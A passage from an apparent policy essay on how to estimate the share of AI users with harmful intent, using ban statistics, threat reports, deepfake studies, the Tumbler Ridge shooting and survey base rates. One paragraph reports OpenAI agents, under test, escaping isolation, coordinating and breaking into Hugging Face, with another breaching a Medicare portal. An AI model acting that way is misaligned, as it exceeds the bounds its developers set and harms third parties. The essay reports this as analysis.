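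A later release shows how badly these figures can mislead. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that WildChat-4.8M kept 3.20 million conversations after 1.54 million toxic ones were removed. Almost a third of the original collection was therefore toxic, which could be misread as evidence that the public is very nasty.

But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period, and excluded data from September 2024 onwards to avoid activity that didn't look like conversation. It also removed 3,099 internet addresses that probably belonged to shared networks or were unusually busy. Those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, or about 218 each. An official who assumed that the toxic third came from a third of the public could be mistaking a few very busy programs for many people.

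Even a perfect toxicity detector wouldn't measure harmful intent. It may flag someone writing an erotic story, but it won't flag a swindler who politely asks for a better covering letter. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives similar reasons for caution about violent language: people discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, or because they are afraid or angry. OpenAI has staff review flagged conversations partly because automated systems can miss intent and nuance.

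When Anthropic compared Clio's results with its existing filters, it found that the filters had wrongly flagged job seekers who uploaded their own CVs, because these contained personal information, and players asking about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. In its threat investigations, OpenAI looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). This method is better, but it needs a history of behaviour, which a new user doesn't have.

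The conversation studies therefore give only a loose idea of q for minor misconduct, and almost none for mass murder.

### Banned accounts and missing denominators

Companies' enforcement records look more like a count of abusers. Anthropic (2025) reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million in the second half. The table also includes the second half of 2024, from Anthropic's first such report (2025). The last column counts material that the company reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for suspected child abuse.

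| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Items reported to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | – |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 |

Anthropic banned more than two million accounts in a year, but many of the people behind them may have meant no harm. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude in a country it doesn't serve. The total could include both extortionists and students who got round a national restriction to do homework, and Anthropic doesn't say how many bans fall under each rule.

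The number of bans can also exceed the number of people banned, since one spammer who opens 1,000 accounts could receive 1,000 bans, and someone who returns after each ban is counted again every time. Anthropic gives no total number of accounts to compare with the bans. If it had 100 million, the bans in the second half of 2025 would equal 1.45% of them, and if it had 30 million, almost 5%, but neither percentage would be q.

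Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Bans doubled between the two halves of 2025, which could mean more abuse, more customers or better detection. The NCMEC figure rose eightfold, but at least some of that rise probably comes from broader detection. In the first half of the year, Anthropic described a system that recognised known abuse images, and by the second half it was also using classifiers, which can find new ones.

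Anthropic overturned about 3.3% of the bans that people appealed in the second half of 2025. If the same share of all 1.45 million bans were mistaken, that would be about 48,000 bans. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because more than 96% of bans drew no appeal. A spammer with spare accounts has no reason to appeal, and an innocent person may move to a competitor instead.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, but gives no total for banned accounts. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European programme on children's online safety, put ChatGPT's audience at around 900 million people a week in April. That is roughly one report for every 7,100 weekly users.

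The comparison gives a sense of scale but not a rate of offending. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image. More people use ChatGPT over six months than in any one week, so the number of users should also be larger. Nobody knows how much abuse the company misses or how much occurs on downloaded models.

Dividing OpenAI's enforcement figures under the EU's Digital Services Act by ChatGPT search's user count would not give a useful rate of abuse, because the enforcement figures cover more services. Williams and Meijer (2026) report in *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. The enforcement figures also cover the rest of ChatGPT, a video generator and a developer forum. In addition, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act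 Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that one item can count as several actions and that the company records warnings as suspensions.

AI companies could produce better figures on misuse without revealing anyone's conversations. They could estimate how many distinct people they ban and for what, and have reviewers check a random sample of accounts that no filter has flagged. These methods would still miss someone planning a rare atrocity in private, but they could provide a reasonable estimate of fraud or harassment.

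### Who the detected abusers are

OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases, which seldom involve ordinary members of the public. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* presents ten cases, including an apparent job scam from Cambodia, comment spam from the Philippines, and covert influence attempts that may have been linked to Russia and Iran. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds romance scams, fake lawyers and what it calls Chinese "cyber special operations". *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts promoting a supposed expert institute.

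In October 2026, OpenAI exposed two elaborately disguised campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread so widely that officials denied them. The centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for.

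The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The operators asked ChatGPT to improve long articles and prepare pitches to editors, as a real journalist might. They also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

Many of these people seem to have misused AI as part of their jobs. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses and the Iranians used it to draft internal reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose members used ChatGPT to polish their work reports. Employees of a propaganda office are a different sort of threat from the ordinary residents who disaster officials feared would turn to crime when order broke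 down.

These reports can't show what share of abusers are states or criminal gangs, though. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and its investigators are likely to find an organised campaign more interesting than a man using ChatGPT to harass a former partner. Ordinary users may commit many small abuses that never become case studies, and the spread of sexual deepfakes suggests that some ordinary users do abuse AI.

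The reports do cast doubt on how well access restrictions stop organised groups. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operatives there used virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The Iranian operators did the same. People who can invent a research centre or seven journalists could probably fake a customer's identity too, so a simple identity check might inconvenience honest users more than them. Strict checks like those in trusted access programmes would be harder to fool.

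OpenAI also says that the October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. If so, AI helped the operators only modestly, and even knowing for certain that they meant harm would be a weak reason to restrict everyone else.

### More software flaws and more exploited ones

Records of software flaws offer a check from outside the AI companies. Researchers number newly found flaws in a public catalogue, and security firms track which ones attackers use. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching and says attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws.

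A steady share of a much larger total means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, about 1,400 of the 100,222 entries would be exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives a higher share, 1.9%, for the first half of 2025, which would mean about 900 exploited flaws if it held for the whole year. On this rough estimate, the number of exploited flaws rose by about half while the number of recorded flaws doubled.

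Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (reported in Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). But VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025.

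The percentage of published flaws that are exploited deserves less attention than it gets. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of these figures, does not calculate it because more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers. The number of published flaws can therefore grow, and the percentage fall, even if attackers' behaviour does not change.

The 1.4% figure is also not an estimate of q. It is a share of flaws, which doesn't show how many attackers there are, since one gang may exploit many flaws and several gangs may exploit the same one. The people who enter flaws in a public catalogue are also mostly trying to get them fixed. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws known to have been found with AI tools, but that list leaves out any that criminals found and kept secret.

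The figures are better evidence about the benefits of wide access. VulnCheck attributes 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5%, to Anthropic's Glasswing programme for vetted partners. Some Glasswing discoveries are probably unpublished because they haven't been fixed yet. Even so, many researchers and companies outside the programme were evidently using AI to find and report flaws.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

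On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described the company's handling of the attacker's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Automated monitoring detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers considered telling the police but decided not to because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching returning users did not detect it, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

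The reviewers may have disagreed. The Standard cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do. British Columbia is suing OpenAI, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that the review team recommended going to the police and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested that claim. OpenAI has not made the conversations public, and in October it went to court to challenge a privacy regulator's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

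This case counts against the strongest version of the sorting claim, that nobody can tell dangerous users from harmless ones in time. OpenAI's system picked out this account from those of hundreds of millions of people, eight months before the attack. The case also counts against any theory that powerful institutions always assume the worst of the public, because if OpenAI misjudged this user, it underestimated the danger.

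But noticing a troubling account is much easier than predicting a murder. To judge the warning, one would need to know how many other accounts looked equally troubling and how many of their owners later attacked someone, and OpenAI hasn't published either number. If there were 1,000 such accounts and one attack, reporting them all would have sent police to 999 people who were not going to kill anybody. Many people would accept that to save eight lives, especially if the police were careful, but it is a different policy from reporting only the one person who would go on to kill.

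OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and no longer requires a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary says the company would report the same account today. WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called this "cold comfort" for the families. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that the Canadian government also asked OpenAI to go back through a year of flagged messages. Looser criteria will probably catch more dangerous people and more harmless ones, but only the failure to catch a dangerous person is likely to reach the news.

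Restricting access did little in this case. The attacker got around the ban by opening another account, and carried out the killings with guns. Without access to the conversations, nobody outside OpenAI and the investigation can say whether ChatGPT made the attack easier. The missed opportunity was a call to the police or someone else who could have helped, and stricter rules about what other users may ask would not have prompted that call.

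### Incidents without a malicious user

Several of the most serious incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved no malicious user. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

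Identity checks on customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the developer was running the agents itself. The break-in would have happened even if q in the formula for expected harm were zero. A supporter of restrictions can fairly reply that the incident shows how much damage such models could do if criminals used them, which strengthens the severity claim. But the incident is at least as good a reason for rules on how developers test and contain their own models, and those rules would not burden ordinary users.

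## Sexual deepfakes: misuse by ordinary users when it became easy

Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, are the strongest evidence against a wholly benign view of AI users. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X made them in enormous numbers with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok's public account and ask it to alter the picture, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

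According to Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a person making a sexual deepfake used to have to find a suitable tool, upload photos of the victim, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. After xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025, one public reply was enough.

On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Users asked it to undress women and children and put them in sexual poses.

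The Guardian described a sample of roughly 500 posts that a doctoral researcher in Dublin had collected. Nearly three-quarters were requests for Grok to add or remove clothing on real women or minors without their consent. Users coached one another on how to word their requests and posted them in reply to women's selfies. Some of the women objected publicly, including one who wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January.

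### How many images, and how many people

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content. The journalists also checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images made by Grok and used AI to help classify them. It judged 12,995 of them (65%) to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made 4.6 million images in the period, so this rate implies about 3 million sexualised images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total, give or take about a fifth for sampling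 error.

The Center's total is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture would qualify. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine who had consented. Some of the 3 million were probably jokes or pictures that people requested of themselves, but jokes about famous people can't explain most of them. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed another 20,000 Grok images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% but public figures in only 6%.

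None of these studies counted the people who made the requests. Three million images could have come from 1.5 million people making two each, or from 30,000 people making 100 each.

Fontana and colleagues did count users, but for a period after X had restricted the feature. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, and were able to analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of them someone had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3% of the conversations analysed and about one in 1,300 of those collected. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

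The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the 19,998 who had asked Grok for an image.

| Users | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 669 users with one case each | 669 | 44% |
| 161 users with several cases | 548 | 36% |
| The 9 most active users | 309 | 20% |

A few heavy users therefore made a large share of the images, but hundreds of other people also made one.

The 4.2% figure is a rough guide at best. It leaves out people whose requests Grok refused and everyone who used Grok in private. Because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations, some users with one confirmed case had probably made other images. But such a sample is more likely to include heavy users than occasional ones, and people who ask a chatbot for pictures on X may not resemble the general public. The fall from 65% to 3% doesn't measure the effect of X's restrictions, because the two studies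 used very different definitions.

### Websites and models made for the purpose

Other tools exist mainly to undress people. Users of "nudification" websites upload a photo of someone clothed and get back a fake nude. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the ten most visited sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. These figures include repeat visits, so a person who came back every day would count about 30 times.

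The targets are often private individuals. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied posts on the anonymous forum 4chan asking others to make sexual deepfakes. About 75% of the requests were for people who weren't celebrities, and 23% of all requests received a matching response. They conclude that users mainly target people they know, which is plausible, although someone who isn't a celebrity may still be a stranger.

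People with a little more skill can adapt an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this can take as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. On Civitai, a website for sharing such models, it found 34,439 variants labelled "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. One depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of roughly 2,000 variants examined more closely on Civitai and another site, 96% depicted women.

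Here too, a few people uploaded a large share of the variants. The Celebrity variants came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded only one variant, but one account had uploaded 975. The number of downloads is a poor measure of abuse, because one person may download dozens of variants and use them to make fully clothed pictures, while one download can produce any number of images. Only 14.5% of the variants carried the tag "sexy", but Civitai prohibits suggestive images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a variant was for.

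Hawkins and colleagues also cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. These figures measure how many pupils the abuse reaches, not how many commit it. If one image circulated through a school of 1,000 pupils, all of them could say they had heard of a deepfake.

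Most people seem to disapprove of sexual deepfakes. Fontana and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans strongly opposed both making and sharing them. People who loot after a disaster also usually face their neighbours' condemnation, but people who make deepfakes can avoid it by staying anonymous or finding others who approve.

### Why so many people did it

The images cost almost nothing to make. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes how users register with an email address and get the first few images free. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid harming anyone real. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

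Users also had little reason to fear punishment. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers reported images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for breach of copyright. They also cite a study that found a new American law did not suppress activity on three deepfake forums.

People on X could see others making requests, getting results and facing no consequences, and the platform's owner had treated the feature as a joke. This resembles the open, collective looting of a riot more than the secretive theft that sometimes follows a disaster. Companies also advertised, and Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post on the platform that invited readers to see "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes".

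The victims were mostly women and girls. About 81% of the people targeted in Fontana and colleagues' sample appeared to be women. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. For most of the 50, the link was indirect. The search found live manipulated images of eight, all women, while 22 appeared on pages that put a politician's name and biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. A service can be nearly harmless for men and still drive women away, so an average risk across all users does not show this imbalance.

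Nobody can say which of these conditions mattered most, because Grok's new feature changed several of them at once. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. That suggests many people would make such images only if it was free or didn't require payment details. But the trend may have been fading anyway, and the limit also kept out people with harmless requests.

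The episode also does not fit the theory of elite panic. xAI's managers may have expected too little misuse, or they may have foreseen it and released the feature anyway.

### Restricting a function or restricting people

X first limited who could use Grok's image tool on the platform by requiring payment. Within a week, on 14 January, it restricted one of the tool's functions, saying it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

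A payment rule selects for willingness to pay, which has little to do with whether users mean harm. Vetting users in advance might not have worked much better, because a person who impulsively uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo may have no record of abuse.

Acting on people's past behavior is more promising. If X had immediately caught the first confirmed case by each user in Fontana and colleagues' sample and blocked that user, and nobody had opened a new account, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The other 55% were users' first confirmed cases, which only a limit on the function could have stopped.

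A limit on a function applies to everyone and doesn't require an estimate of how many users are malicious. Blocking sexual deepfakes also hinders honest people little, since hardly anyone has a good reason to digitally undress a stranger in a photo without permission. A similar limit on hacking would hinder network defenders much more.

The function is hard to define. After the January change, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. Many of the requests that Fontana and colleagues studied were for small edits, such as a shorter hem, a sheerer fabric or a different pose, and 75% of the conversations combined at least two types of change. Any one of these edits could be innocent. A filter strict enough to stop them all would sometimes block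 a dressmaker or an adult editing their own holiday photo.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating whether the Grok images broke their laws, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X. Britain and the United States now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues. Removal helps only after someone has made the image, and often not until the victim has found it.

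The EU went further and banned the tools. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the decision to the outrage over Grok. The ban, part of the EU's AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person in sexual activity, unless the person has given explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. As PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* sets out, it prohibits three things:

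- selling or supplying an AI system whose purpose is to make such content;
- supplying a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it;
- using a system as a "deployer" to make it.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps mostly applies to businesses, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, and that national authorities are the main enforcers. Legislators could support the ban without assuming anything about the average European, and they left image generators' other functions available to the public.

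Enforcement had barely started when the ban took effect, and Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten largest sites from Germany and Italy that morning. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent, which does not stop people who are willing to lie. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) quotes Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a target of deepfakes, who compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge enforcement, and the Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these tools.

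Open-weight models will be a lasting problem for regulators. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. If regulators close such a site, its owners can reopen it under another name using their downloaded copy of the model. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the law to impose duties on the app stores, payment firms and web hosts that these businesses depend on.

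### From common abuse to mass murder

The prevalence claim is partly true for this kind of harm. When abuse was free, quick and apparently acceptable to others, a noticeable minority of ordinary users took part. A developer planning a similar tool should expect the same and would be negligent to rely on most people's decency.

The share of users with harmful intent depends on the harm. The 4.2% rate for deepfakes is 42,000 people per million, while Righetti's highest central estimate of how many people would try to start an epidemic was 0.3 per million a year, among biologists. The deepfake rate can't reasonably be substituted for that estimate. A request to Grok took seconds, and some users may have told themselves it was a joke, whereas a biological attack takes long preparation, could kill the attacker, and couldn't be mistaken for a prank.

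The Grok episode supports the warning that past attempts at biological attacks are a poor guide to what people would do if such attacks became easy. At its peak in 2023, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos. Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Videos and images aren't equivalent, but an estimate of demand based on that forum would have been far too low. Still, the number of people who will make sexualised images doesn't indicate how many want to kill strangers and are held back only by the difficulty.

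## Measuring harmful intent and testing officials' estimates of it

Nobody has directly counted the AI users who mean harm, but economists have tested how honest strangers are and how well other people can predict their honesty. In one experiment, researchers handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries and recorded whether the employee who took each one contacted its owner. In virtually every country, people were more likely to return wallets that contained more money, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *Research on Human Honesty* (2019).

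On average, employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it, according to Scientific American, and security cameras or witnesses made no difference. In three countries the researchers also tried a larger sum, about $94, which raised the rate by roughly another ten percentage points, The Economist reports.

Most of the 299 Americans whom the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite, that people would be more likely to keep a wallet with more money in it, and the University of Zurich reports that many academic economists did too. They assumed that temptation would outweigh people's wish to think of themselves as honest. An official who expects a more capable model to tempt more users into crime is making a similar guess, and the wallet results are a reason to test it.

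They are not a reason to dismiss it, since about half of the employees who received a wallet with money in it never reported it, whether they were dishonest or just didn't bother. The employees were also at work and could see whose wallet it was, unlike someone alone with a chatbot. The experiment measured how typical people behave, so it can't help assess a severity claim, which concerns perhaps one person in a million.

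People also overestimate how many others behave badly online. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of 1,090 Americans in total. In the first, participants read how researchers had used software to find severely toxic comments on Reddit, then guessed what share of active accounts had posted at least one in 18 months. The average guess was 38%, and the true figure was about 3%. Participants also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, compared with a measured 8.5%.

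Participants guessed that accounts with at least one toxic post wrote 38% of all the content on Reddit, close to the actual figure of a third. But they mistakenly attributed that content to a large number of people instead of a few very active ones. An official who read WildChat's toxicity figures could easily make the same mistake about chatbot users.

The size of the error depends on the definition of toxic. Lee and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if the software estimated that nine in ten readers would find it severely toxic. When they lowered the threshold to five in ten, the true share rose to 33%, about 8 points below the average guess across all three studies. The strict definition is the fairer comparison, however, because participants in the second study were good at recognising which comments met it. Even so, 177 of those 185 people guessed too high.

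People tend to overestimate the size of small groups of any kind, perhaps because they hedge towards the middle when unsure. The three studies included no question about a rare but harmless behaviour for comparison, so they don't prove that Americans are especially suspicious of one another. The cause may not matter much for AI policy, because an official who overestimates every small number will overestimate q, the share of users with harmful intent, whatever they think of human nature.

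### People who say they want destruction

Some surveys ask people directly about destructive wishes. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) developed a scale for the "need for chaos," a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures. Respondents rate their agreement with seven statements, including that society should be burned to the ground and that they sometimes have an urge to destroy something beautiful. The average score among 1,004 Americans was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most people rejected most of the statements.

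In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues gave the scale to about 12,000 people in four countries and grouped them by their pattern of answers. The "High Chaos" group, whose members agreed strongly with nearly every item, made up 5% of the American sample, 3% of the British, 8% of the Australian and 10% of the Canadian. Another 8% to 13% were "Rebuilders", who wanted to tear down institutions but took no pleasure in destruction for its own sake.

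Five per cent of American adults would be about 13 million people. If that many wanted to destroy society and were prepared to act, it would be obvious without a survey. The scale probably measures anger and alienation much better than it measures plans. Similarly, *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, an American survey, found that most people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to commit it themselves.

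The share also depends heavily on the threshold researchers use, so someone could choose a figure to alarm or reassure a minister. An early abstract on the need for chaos, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, describes chaotic motivations as "having some hold in up to 40 percent" of Americans. Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea that American society should be* (2025) reports that 14% of 1,000 Americans agreed that society should be burned to the ground, and 4% agreed strongly.

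### How careless answers swamp rare ones

Some respondents click at random, misread the question or enjoy giving an outrageous answer. Arceneaux and colleagues found that between 15% and 21% of each sample answered near the middle of the scale on everything. In the United States and Britain, this group tended to admit that they didn't take surveys seriously, so the researchers mostly left them out of the analysis. Petersen and colleagues added two statements worded the opposite way to check for people who agree with anything, and the distribution of scores barely changed. These checks help, but *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) describes inattentive respondents who get past the usual screening.

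The wording of the answers can greatly increase the error caused by people who respond at random. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains that on some surveys of political violence, four of the five possible answers count as accepting it. If 10% of respondents pick an answer at random, they add 8 percentage points to the apparent support for violence.

An error of a few percentage points does limited damage to an estimate of 40% but makes an estimate of one in a million worthless. Suppose researchers ask 10,000 people whether they would start a deadly epidemic if they could. If one of them truly would, and 2% of the others say yes carelessly or as a joke, the survey will record about 200 false yes answers and at most one true one.

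A larger sample can't fix the survey. Even if researchers knew that exactly 2% of people answer yes carelessly, they would need about 80 billion respondents to clearly distinguish an extra one in a million from chance variation. The survey can also undercount, since a person seriously planning a massacre has good reason to lie to a pollster.

### Counting people who acted

Joking answers can't distort historical records, which are based on what people did. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) observed that researchers on existential risk had seldom discussed who would destroy the world if they had the means. No register of such people exists, but there are records of people who attempted destruction on a smaller scale.

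*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes databases of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots that University of Maryland researchers compiled from public sources. They record 593 ideologically motivated events worldwide from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of those attacks and attempts used a biological agent, and all the biological attacks since 2011 have used toxins, which can't spread from person to person. A separate database lists 541 individuals, including ordinary criminals, who have used or tried to get any of these weapons since 1932.

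That is about six people a year worldwide. The figure overcounts would-be mass killers because it includes people who wanted to poison one victim. It also undercounts them because it leaves out anyone investigators never identified, and probably many people in countries with less open courts, since more than a third of the 541 operated in the United States. It also misses people who wanted to kill many and chose bombs over these weapons. Of 32 plots whose planners are known to have given up on these weapons, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional ones.

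*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of biological crime and terrorism that range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Many recorded incidents were hoaxes or threats. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone.

All these records share the weakness that people rarely attempt what they expect to fail at. Mass shootings are a useful comparison because many Americans can legally buy a suitable gun. Peterson and Densley (2026), in *Trends and Recommendations*, count 202 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2025, defined as attacks that killed at least four victims. Given the average population over that period, this is roughly one person per 80 million a year, or 0.0125 per million. That rate is, by coincidence, close to Righetti's central figure of 0.01 per million for members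 of the general public who would try to start an epidemic.

Although the means were fairly easy to obtain, very few people killed on this scale. This is some of the best evidence against the fear that large numbers of people would kill if it were not so difficult. But it counts only attackers who succeeded, and Peterson and Densley cite research that found more mass shootings in states with looser gun laws and more guns, which suggests that ease of access does matter. More than a third of the shooters died by suicide during the attack, so the threat of prison would not have deterred them. About half had a connection to the place they attacked, such as a job there. A grudge against a workplace is quite different from a wish to kill a million strangers, and nobody knows how many people with such a grudge would also attempt killing on that scale.

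### The missing survey of people who set the rules

Sociologists have asked emergency managers and police whether they expect panic and looting, but no well-known survey has asked AI policy-makers, laboratory staff or the people who run misuse evaluations what share of users they think are malicious. The nearest substitute is Righetti's small panel on bioterrorism, whose members estimated how many people would attempt one type of crime. Without a broader survey, critics can only infer officials' beliefs from their policies, but officials who think very few users are malicious may still adopt a strict policy.

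Such a survey would be cheap. It should ask about specific harms, because "malicious" could cover anything from insulting a celebrity to releasing a virus. For example, out of every million people who use a general chatbot this year, how many will try to use it to defraud someone? How many will try to use it to make a sexual image of a real person, break into a computer, or kill a large number of people? Respondents should be able to answer "fewer than one".

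A few questions with known answers, some of them about rare but harmless behaviour, would show whether respondents overestimate all small numbers or only the number of malicious people. Members of the public should answer the same questions. If officials gave lower and more accurate estimates than the public, as British police did on some disaster myths, the theory of elite panic would fit AI policy badly.

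The survey should also ask whether respondents would still support a restriction if harmful users were a hundred times rarer than they think. Those who say yes are basing their support on the severity of the harm, the difficulty of telling harmful users from others, or both. An experiment could test this more reliably. In their third study, Lee and colleagues told a random half of the participants how few accounts were toxic. Those participants then felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country, though their general trust in human nature did not change. Researchers could similarly give a random half of officials an accurate figure for fraud on a chatbot, then ask all of them which rules they favour. If the informed half wanted looser rules than the others, overestimating the prevalence of fraud would be part of the reason officials favour stricter ones.

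### Scoring forecasts against audits

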